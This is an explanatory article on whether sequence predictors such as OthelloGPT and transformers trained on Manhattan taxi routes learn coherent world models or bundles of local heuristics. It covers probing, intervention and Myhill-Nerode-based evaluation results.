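# Heuristic bundles versus coherent world models in trained sequence predictors

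## What it means for a sequence predictor to have a map

A sequence predictor is a model that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Large language models start out as sequence predictors for text, but the same kind of model can learn from the turns of taxi rides, the moves of board games or the successive positions of a planet. Such models are often almost perfect on material that resembles their training data. Researchers disagree about what produces that accuracy. It could come from a world model, which is an internal representation of a domain's states, and of how they change, that the system uses to predict or act. It could also come from a heuristic bundle, which is a set of many local rules, each right in a limited range of cases, that together give good answers without one general procedure. Some papers call this a "bag of heuristics".

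The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting.

The answer matters for AI risk because a system pursuing a goal in unfamiliar circumstances has to anticipate what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) links the ability to reach new goals to a learned model of the environment. A system that runs on a collection of local rules may be worse at this, and also harder to predict.

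### Next-token training

Before training, developers split the data into tokens. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words; in a model of taxi rides, a token can be a single turn, such as "north". The model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. It is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to reduce the average penalty over many sequences.

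The training penalty depends only on a model's predictions. Whether a taxi model has a correct street map affects its penalty only where the difference changes a prediction. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that we can therefore learn little from the training objective about how a model meets it.

Most current language models, and most of the models in this debate, are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts that token's running record, called the residual stream. Each stream passes through a stack of blocks containing two kinds of layer. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more of that token's content the layer copies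 across. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each stream separately, combining the information already there and adding associated information from the weights. Both layers add their results to the stream without replacing its earlier contents. After the last block, the model converts the final token's stream into scores for possible next tokens, and the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a taxi has gone north, south and east. An attention layer can copy information about the first two turns into the residual stream at the third, and an MLP can combine all three. The result might represent "the taxi is at the southeast corner" or just "a north and an east have occurred". The architecture allows both, so knowing the architecture isn't enough to tell which one a model has learned.

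### Four junctions and two predictors

In a simple example, the street map is a square with a junction at each corner and a two-way street along each side. Every trip in the training data starts at the southwest corner and takes a shortest route to the northeast corner. The only two such trips are "north, east, stop" and "east, north, stop".

The state is the set of facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. A taxi's state is its location and destination, but the destination here never varies, so the current junction is enough.

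One predictor stores the four junctions and the four streets, keeps track of the current junction and outputs any turn that lies on a shortest remaining route. The other stores no junctions at all, only four rules:

- before any turn, go north or east;
- after a north but no east, go east;
- after an east but no north, go north;
- after both a north and an east, stop.

The two predictors are indistinguishable on the familiar trips. If both trips are equally common, the best prediction for the first turn gives north and east a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69. Everything after that turn is certain and adds no loss. Both predictors reach this minimum, so further training on the same trips gives no reason to prefer the map.

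If the street along the top of the square is closed while the taxi is at the northwest corner, the map predictor can remove that street from its list and find the remaining route, which is south, east, north. The rule predictor outputs "east", which leads into the closed street. A trained network has no such list for an experimenter to edit, so testers usually override the model's chosen turn and watch how it continues. If someone forces the rule predictor to turn south instead of east, the two predictors compare as follows.

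| Turns so far | Actual junction | Map predictor's next output | Rule predictor's next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | northwest | south | east (closed) |
| north, south | southwest | east | east |
| north, south, east | southeast | north | stop |

The rule predictor's "east" at the southwest corner is right by luck. One turn later it has counted one "north" and one "east", and it ends the trip a block short of the destination.

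A world model is coherent if it treats a state the same way however the system reached it, and distinguishes between different states. The rules meet neither condition. "East" and "north, south, east" lead to the same junction, but the rules continue the first with "north" and end the second. "North, east" and "north, south, east" lead to different junctions, but the rules end both.

The two training trips are in distribution, meaning they are like the training data, while a trip with a south in it is out of distribution. Someone could patch the rules, for instance by adding "a south cancels an earlier north". With enough patches, the rule predictor would agree with the map on every possible trip through this square, and it would be hard to say what the map has that the rules lack, apart from brevity. So the contrast is partly one of degree, and there are more than two steps. Mitchell (2025),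 in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale, due to the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that orders models by the questions they can help to answer. A look-up table holds only memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, a mechanical orrery also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can compute what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

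### Represented, used, and reliable in strange situations

Nobody knows in advance whether a real network contains a bundle of heuristics or a coherent world model. To find out, it helps to ask whether the network represents the state, whether it uses that representation, and whether the representation holds out of distribution. For a single model, the answer may be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

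Researchers usually look for a represented state with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the current junction, from the model's internal activity. They run the model on many trips, record the activity at one layer, label each recording with the true junction and train the probe on some of the recordings. If the probe then predicts the junction correctly from the remaining recordings, that layer contains the information in an accessible form.

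Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this procedure into a definition. Let *w* be the situation in the world, here the ride so far, and *α(w)* the input that the network receives, here the list of turns. Let *f* be the part of the network up to the chosen layer, *g* the probe, and *φ(w)* a simplified description of the situation, here the current junction. The layer contains a world model if

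*g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)*

at least to a good approximation, with both *g* and *φ* drawn from classes of simple functions fixed beforehand. In words, reading the junction out of the network gives the same result as looking at the street.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the junction itself from leftover traces of the turns, and its success would then not show that the network had done so. Many researchers therefore use only linear probes, which compute weighted sums. But even a linear probe can sometimes compute the answer itself. On the four-junction square, the taxi's position is norths minus souths and easts minus wests, which a linear probe could compute from the raw list of turns without the network. Li and colleagues accordingly call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, and "emergent" only if none can read it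 from the output. They also suggest replacing the network with a random function to see whether a probe still succeeds.

Their definition is deliberately modest. It covers the current state but not the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy it without representing any streets. It also doesn't mention how well the network performs. A look-up table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but Li and colleagues see little point in saying that the table has a model of the game. Because the equation only has to hold approximately, a network can meet the definition and still rely on assorted heuristics for much of what it does.

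A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. A layer might hold the taxi's position in one half of its activity while all later layers read only the other half. Researchers test for this with interventions, in which they edit the internal activity and see whether the output changes as the edited fact would require. In the open square, a taxi at the northwest corner should go east. If an experimenter edits the activity to encode the southeast corner and the output changes to "north", the network is using its representation of position.

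Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron therefore affected the tone, although it did not generally determine the next character. Li and colleagues reserve the term "causally complete" for a representation that determines the whole output, and they doubt that anyone will find one in a system like ChatGPT.

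Probes and interventions on familiar trips cannot show whether a representation holds up on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have to test the model in unfamiliar situations to find out, and the results are easy to misread. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that behaviour does not settle which mechanism produced it. A taxi model may attempt an impossible turn because its map contains a street that does not exist, or because it has a good map but has lost track of its position. Success is ambiguous too, as the lucky "east" in the table shows.

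Some of the disagreement about world models comes from conflating these questions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a weak sense of "world model" from a strong one. A model has a world model in the weak sense if the state can be decoded from its activity. The strong sense also requires the representation to be coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation to new situations. A probe can establish that a model has a world model in the weak sense without showing whether it meets any of the further requirements.

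### The dispute over language models

The case for world models in language models starts from the difficulty of predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls text "a projection of the world". On this view, a network that predicts the next word accurately across a wide range of texts has to recover what lies behind them, and so learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of people and their circumstances. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah hold similar views.

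In the four-junction square, four rules were as accurate as the map, so this does not follow from accuracy alone. But the square had only two trips. With more varied data, the rules need more and more exceptions, and a compact model becomes the simpler way to predict. Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then abruptly begins to generalise to new ones. The change usually comes with a drop in the network's internal complexity, as one would expect if it had replaced many stored cases with something more compact.

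In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, concluded that claims of emergent abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence". She found some evidence for such models in transformers trained on narrow domains such as board games and mazes, but also evidence that large collections of heuristics produced the same abilities. Her explanation points to a weakness in the argument from difficulty. Humans have little working memory and limited energy, which may be why they need abstract models. A network with enormous numbers of parameters can store enormous numbers of specific rules, so it may never face the same pressure to form abstract models. She guesses that researchers might have to impose similar limits on machines to get them to think more abstractly.

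Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further than Mitchell. He holds that current language models lack world models in principle, and he has proposed a different architecture. Quanta Magazine also favored the heuristics view, citing a model that gave near-perfect directions through Manhattan until researchers blocked a few streets. Beckmann and colleagues have since re-examined that case. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use cases from the philosophy of science to address a separate question, whether even a coherent world model would amount to understanding.

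By October 2026 the disagreement had narrowed but not ended. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that language models mostly have world models in the weak sense, and that world models in the strong sense are within reach in some domains. The best evidence that a network represents a state and uses that representation still comes from limited domains, especially small transformers trained on board games.

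## Othello: a board representation computed by many local rules

Both sides of the dispute cite OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers have found both a world model and a large collection of heuristics in it.

### Why a legal move depends on the whole board

Black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divide the conditions for a legal move into three. The square must be empty, it must be the player's turn, and the new disc must trap an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The line can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and every trapped disc flips to the player's colour. A player who cannot trap any discs misses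 a turn.

In the notation of the OthelloGPT papers, letters label the rows from the top and numbers label the columns. Black can open at C5 because the white disc at D5 then lies between C5 and the black disc at E5. D5 turns black. If white replies at C6, D5 lies on the diagonal between C6 and the white disc at E4, so it turns white again. D5 has now changed colour twice, although neither player has played there.

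A list of moves directly shows which squares hold a disc, since discs never leave the board, but not what colour each disc is. A disc's colour depends on every capture that has flipped it, and each of those captures depended on the colours on the board at the time. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore describes legality as a global property of the position, which no simple local feature of the previous move can determine. To predict legal moves reliably, a network needs to track the state of the board in some form.

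### Training on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and the input didn't include any information about which squares were adjacent. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games. Another learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so it only had to predict which moves were legal. Most later studies use the model trained on synthetic games.

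On new games, the synthetic model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers retrained it on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. Memorised sequences cannot explain this result, although different openings can lead to the same board.

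Checking only the most probable move makes the model look slightly better than it is. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Missed turns also cause errors, because the list of moves does not mark them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those that followed a missed turn.

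Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes never had an error rate below 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks reached an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, but misclassified about a quarter of squares when trained on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. They adjusted the activity at a middle layer until the probe classified one square differently, for example as holding a black disc instead of a white one. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have drawn on unedited information. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves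 that were predicted and legal moves that were missing. The average number of errors per position was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it.

The method worked even better on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, reducing the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This shows that the step from board to legal moves generalises to boards far outside the training distribution. However, the experimenters created these boards by editing the network's activity, so the result doesn't show how well the network computes a board from an unusual list of moves.

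### "Mine" and "yours"

The probes in this first experiment were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves, as van Duijn and colleagues note. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes with the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

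The change of labels matters because a disc that is "mine" is black when black is to move and white when white is to move. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of the two can do. Because Othello's rules are the same for both players, a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn the rules only once. Some of OthelloGPT's attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each copy information separately, read only every second move and so collect one player's moves at a time.

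Garg's re-test shows that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the labels. Garg first predicted the board without computing flips, using which player placed each disc and how long ago. This baseline was right for about 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

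The linear result also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned "yours" into "mine" by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. They also erased a disc from the representation, with 0.02 errors. A separate linear probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped. In *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, an earlier account of the finding, Nanda concluded that the network had gone beyond surface statistics and "learned to model the underlying process that generated that data".

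Two later results suggest that the representation is single and organised. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts, which separate probes for each square do not, and reports that the directions share structure. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second copy of the board. They deleted the directions that their probes had used after layer 5 and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels, so the layer holds no second copy that a linear probe can find.

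Nanda and colleagues also found a sign that the network does not rely only on its board representation to predict moves. For each position, they compared the first layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. If the network always computed the board first, the predictions would never become legal before the board was correct. From about move 30 they sometimes did, and more often towards the end of the game. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut such as checking what surrounds an empty square may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses the board and the shortcuts together.

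### Seven other language models

OthelloGPT is one small network, and its board representation might be peculiar to its design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same data. After training on all the synthetic games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help and in many cases made the models worse.

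Yuan and Søgaard took the internal activity of two models on the same games, looked for a linear map from one to the other, and measured how similar the two were after mapping. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes of individual squares, because it compares whole representations without telling a probe what to look for.

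The comparison is weaker evidence for a correct board than it looks. Yuan and Søgaard aligned models trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games these models made illegal predictions about 27% to 38% of the time. An accurate board can hardly explain the alignment between models that make so many illegal predictions. Shared heuristics or shared information about past moves could also make them similar.

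A second test suggests that the models are better at predicting the next move in recorded games than at continuing a game themselves. Yuan and Søgaard had the models predict two moves in a row. If each move fails less than 0.1% of the time, a pair should fail less than about 0.2% of the time. The models trained on all the synthetic games failed on 2.8% to 6.2% of pairs.

### One rule on the board

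Probes and edits show that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its predictions, but they don't show how the network computes it. In 2024 a group of researchers tried to reverse-engineer how the network gets from moves to the board and from the board to legal moves. Their best guess was that it had learned many independent heuristics.

The natural place to look for such heuristics is the MLP layers, which consist of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream. If the sum is high enough, the neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron can therefore work as an if-then rule, with the weighted sum as the condition and the added vector as the consequence.

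*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the 2024 project, traces one such rule. A4 lies on the top edge of the board, with B4, C4 and D4 below it in the same column. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, OthelloGPT shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a sensible guess because a disc at A4 often captures discs down the column, and captured discs count as "theirs" for the player who moves next.

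But a move at A4 can also capture along the top row or down a diagonal without capturing anything in the column. The rule doesn't check for this. In a sample of 50 games, the rule performed as follows.

| B4 and C4 after the move at A4 | What the rule does | Games |
|---|---|---|
| both "theirs" | activates, correctly | 37 |
| at least one empty | stays inactive, correctly | 6 |
| both occupied, at least one "mine" | activates, wrongly | 7 |

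One neuron in the second layer carries out the rule. A first-layer neuron activates it when a player moves at A4, and another blocks it if B4 is still empty, using information that three attention heads have copied from earlier in the list of moves. In the seven games where the rule was wrong, the model corrected the error by the fifth of its eight layers.

The model combines several rules to compute the state of a square. In the position that the case study follows most closely, this rule accounts for 20 to 25% of the change at C4 between the first two layers, and other neurons contribute in the same direction. The rule is also specific to its location and doesn't apply to the same arrangement one column over, whereas a person who knows Othello applies one capture rule everywhere on the board.

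### Rules for legal moves

The researchers found clearer rules in the second half of the process. A move is legal if at least one suitable line of discs starts from its square, and the board has 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns for a particular move almost without error. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered about three quarters of all patterns. (Researchers number OthelloGPT's layers from 0 to 7.)

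To test whether these neurons affect the predictions, the team ablated them (switched them off). Ablating the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect was specific but small, as one would expect if many neurons support each move. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by 15% on average. Those neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves, possibly because training on random games rewards the network for giving every legal move the same probability.

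Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. They may encode cruder rules of thumb, for instance that corners are rarely available early in a game.

The team had worked through the details of only one rule for computing the board, and conjectured that the network computes the rest of the board in the same way. It could not rule out that OthelloGPT had learned a single succinct algorithm alongside the heuristics.

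Singh and colleagues, who include two members of the 2024 team, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the state of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

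The researchers then replaced these well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees across whole groups of layers, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons instead sharply reduced performance, most of all in layers 5 and 6. So the trees capture much of what these neurons contribute to the network's predictions.

In a finer test, the researchers ablated the neurons that detect one line through a given square, such as a diagonal. They then compared positions where that diagonal made the move legal (the targeted cases) with positions where a row or column did (the controls). The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points in the targeted cases and 3.1 in the controls. Outside the centre of the board, it fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls. But the network still predicted most moves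 without the neurons that were supposed to detect their legality. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that their trees miss.

A 2025 bachelor's thesis describes one such mechanism and partly disagrees with the view that the heuristics are unrelated. Singh and colleagues describe its main finding as global "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and which their own method cannot capture. The thesis also analyses captures with many local rules that share one form: in a given direction, a given number of discs that are "mine" lie before a disc that is "yours" at a given square.

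### One board, many rules

The finding of a world model is compatible with the finding of many heuristics, unless a world model has to include a tidy procedure for computing the representation as well as the representation itself. Li and Nanda's experiments concern the representation, while the heuristics concern the steps before and after it. Singh and colleagues' trees take the state of the board as their input, so a neuron that fits its tree well is evidence for a rule that works on a board.

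The editing experiments also rule out the purest form of the heuristic account. If OthelloGPT worked like the rule predictor on the four-junction square, which kept no record of its position, we would not expect editing its activity to change one disc to produce the right set of new legal moves, especially on boards that cannot occur. Its local rules write to a shared board and read from it, though some may bypass it late in the game.

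Any network of this kind can also be expected to use many local rules, because it has too few layers to update the board after each move. Those updates would take up to 60 sequential steps, and OthelloGPT has eight layers. An attention layer can read only what earlier layers have computed at previous moves. If the board after move 20 is complete in the fifth layer, the sixth layer can use it to complete the board after move 21, the seventh can complete move 22, and the eighth can complete move 23, leaving no layer for move 24. Nanda and colleagues likewise note that a network that updated the board move by move would need as many layers as the game has moves.

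The network therefore has to work on all the moves at once, using boards that are only partly computed. One way to do this is to apply rules that are probably right and then correct the errors. Researchers who discussed the 2024 findings thought it plausible that OthelloGPT is already close to the best its architecture allows. Separate rules for separate squares are also less wasteful than they look, because the network has to check every square in the same pass and would need many copies of even a perfectly general rule.

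On this view, a list of local checks doesn't by itself show that an algorithm is missing. An ordinary program for finding legal moves may be a few nested loops, but the processor running it performs a long series of checks on particular squares. Parallel hardware could run these checks all at once, and someone who saw only the hardware would find no loop. A better test is whether a short description could generate all the rules. The rules in the bachelor's thesis nearly meet this test. The A4 rule does less well because it omits a condition of the real capture rule.

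The argument from depth explains why the rules run in parallel, but it doesn't show that they are as general or accurate as they could be. OthelloGPT has 25 million parameters for a fairly simple game, so Mitchell's point about spare capacity applies to it. The 2024 team suspected that the remaining illegal predictions come from rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, but had not yet examined those errors.

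Local rules also put coherence at risk. The A4 rule depends on the order of moves as well as on the board, so two games that reach the same position can produce different errors at first, and the network treats them alike only if later layers remove the difference. OthelloGPT, trained on 20 million random games, seems largely to remove it. The version trained on championship games does not. Cao and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that it can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board.

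## Manhattan taxi routes: near-perfect directions that fail under detours

The championship model's inconsistency is one result of a study that was mainly about taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan and tested whether the models had recovered the street map. If training on directions alone produced a map, people could build a navigation tool for a city without surveying it. Streets are also a convenient test case because the researchers had the correct map and anyone can see when a map is wrong.

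### Three ways to make a route

The researchers' map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street runs one way between two intersections and has one of eight compass labels, such as N or SW. No two streets leaving the same intersection share a label, so a starting point and a list of labels determine exactly one route. The median intersection has only two exits.

Each training sequence lists a trip's origin, destination and turns, followed by an end-of-trip token. The state is therefore the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million possible states.

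The researchers started from records of taxi rides in early 2014, released by the city's taxi commission. These records contain pickup and drop-off points but no routes, so the researchers constructed the routes themselves.

| Training set | How the researchers made the routes | Sequences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route from each pickup point to its drop-off point | 2.9 million | 120 million |
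| Noisy shortest paths | The same, on 50 versions of the map with randomly lengthened streets, to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion |
| Random walks | Between 3 and 100 random legal turns from a random intersection | 91 million | 4.7 billion |

For each set they trained a 12-layer transformer with 89 million parameters and a 48-layer one with 1.5 billion, and kept whichever predicted new routes better. That was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

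All three models produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of trips between pairs of points they had not seen in training, when they always took their most probable turn. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy-shortest-path model and 99% for the random-walk model, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

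### Why legal moves prove so little

Researchers had usually tested such models by checking whether the most probable next token was legal, as in the first Othello experiments. All three taxi models score 1.00 on this test after rounding.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that allows exactly the legal tokens after every possible sequence also allows exactly the legal sequences, and so has recovered all the rules of its world. But a model can score nearly perfectly on this test and still be far from recovering the rules.

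The paper illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. With 1,000 rows, a "model" that ignores the board and picks a column at random gets a nearly perfect score. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards without a full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and every guess on those boards is legal.

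The test's weakness is that very different boards can allow the same next moves. Telling them apart requires looking more than one move ahead.

### The boundary between two states

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, makes this idea precise. It concerns deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states where each token leads from a given state to exactly one next state. If such an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two states there is some sequence of tokens, possibly long, that is legal from one and illegal from the other.

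Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of shortest sequences that reveal the difference. Let *L(q)* be the set of all sequences that are legal from state *q*. A sequence *a₁a₂…aₖ* belongs to the boundary from *q₁* to *q₂* if

- the whole sequence is in *L(q₁)* but not in *L(q₂)*, and
- every shorter beginning of it is in both *L(q₁)* and *L(q₂)*.

In other words, the sequence goes equally well from both states until its last token, which is legal only on the path from *q₁*.

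The smallest useful example is the column game with two columns and two rows. After an opening move on the left (L), the left column has one free space and the right column has two. After an opening move on the right (R), the left column has two and the right has one. Both boards allow L and R as the next move, so a test of next moves cannot distinguish them. The boundary from the first board to the second consists of the sequences RR, LRR and RLR. Each puts two more discs in the right column, which has room for them only on the first board.

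A model has a boundary too, made up of the sequences it allows after one history but not after another. Comparing this boundary with the true one gives two scores. Recall is the share of sequences in the true boundary that the model allows after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct.

Suppose a model handles the second board correctly but overlooks the disc on the first, so it allows two more moves in each column there. It allows RR, LRR and RLR after the first opening and rejects them after the second, so its recall is 3/3. But it also wrongly distinguishes the boards by LLRR, LRLR and RLLR, which would overfill the left column. Three of the six sequences in the model's boundary are correct, so its precision is 3/6. The random guesser allows everything on both boards, so its recall is zero.

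### The compression and distinction tests

The distinction test calculates precision and recall for pairs of different states, using a route to each state, and averages the results over 1,000 random pairs. The boundaries are too large to list in full, so the test uses sequences of up to five turns for the true boundary and 30 sampled continuations for the model's.

The compression test uses two different routes to the same state. The true boundary is empty because the same turns are legal whichever way the taxi came. Any sequence in the model's boundary is therefore an error, and a single error reduces the score for that pair of routes to zero. The rule predictor on the four-junction square fails this test at the southeast corner.

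Trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 1%. For the compression test, they pick a random intersection and destination, then build two routes of equal length to that intersection by walking backwards along random streets. The model generates 30 complete continuations of one route, using only allowed turns. The pair of routes fails if any turn in these continuations has a probability below 1% when the continuation follows the other route.

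| Model | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths do badly on both tests. The random-walk model distinguishes states almost perfectly, but for half of them it treats two routes to the same place differently.

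The kind of route in the training data seems to matter more to the random-walk model's lead than model size or the amount of data. The model for noisy shortest paths has the same 48-layer design and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its training set, while the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion in one pass through its own. Later studies have looked into why varied data helps.

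### How much the scores show

The distinction test is somewhat unfair to models trained on shortest paths. It compares their predictions with every legal turn, but they were trained only on turns that bring the taxi closer to its destination. The map predictor on the four-junction square has the same problem. The legal turns are north and west at the southeast corner, and south and east at the northwest corner, so the boundary from southeast to northwest is "north" and "west". At the southeast corner the map predictor allows only "north", since "west" leads away from the destination, so its recall is one half even though its map is perfect. On a larger map precision could also fall, because a good route planner may reject a legal turn at one intersection because it leads the wrong way.

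This objection does not apply to compression. A planner with a good map would give the same directions from the same place, however the taxi got there, so scores of 0.05 and 0.10 are much stronger evidence against a coherent map.

The compression test is very strict, however. If each continuation is 50 turns long, 30 continuations contain 1,500 turns, and a single disagreement makes the pair of routes fail. If disagreements were independent, about one in every 2,200 turns would make half of all pairs fail. A disagreement can also be slight, since a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a contradiction. When the researchers compared only the first turn after each route, the random-walk model's compression score was 1.00.

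The threshold matters as well. For the random-walk model, a smaller run of the tests gave the following results.

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold gives the model a perfect score on every metric, so Vafa and colleagues consider their conclusion stable. The random-walk model also came out ahead when they changed the definition of an allowed turn in other ways. But it looks much closer to coherent at a threshold of 0.01% than at 1%, so the 0.50 figure doesn't measure how much of the map is right.

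The score also varied between versions of the experiment. The first version of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (June 2024) reported a score of 0.68 for the random-walk model at the same threshold. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that training did not converge in one pass through the random walks. After six passes, their ordinary next-token model scored 0.65. When Beckmann and colleagues re-ran the original code in 2026, they got 0.101, 0.054 and 0.524 for the three models, very close to the published figures.

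The shortest-path model's compression scores were worse at intersections with more two-way streets. Vafa and colleagues report this correlation but don't explain it.

### Drawing the map a model implies

Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each model's directions to make the errors visible. They had the model generate a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origins and destinations, then looked for a street map on which those routes would be possible.

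Their algorithm starts with the city's intersections in their real positions and no streets. It follows each route turn by turn and adds the real street wherever there is one. If a turn has no real street, the algorithm invents one to whichever intersection within half a mile lets the route continue for the most further turns. In the main version, no intersection can have more than four exits, which is the maximum in the real city. If a route cannot fit within these limits, the algorithm leaves it unfinished.

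The map for the random-walk model contains many invented streets. Some are labelled with the wrong direction, such as a street labelled northwest that heads east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) mentions invented roads and leaps across Central Park. Maps for the other two models were no better, and allowing more exits or longer streets did not help.

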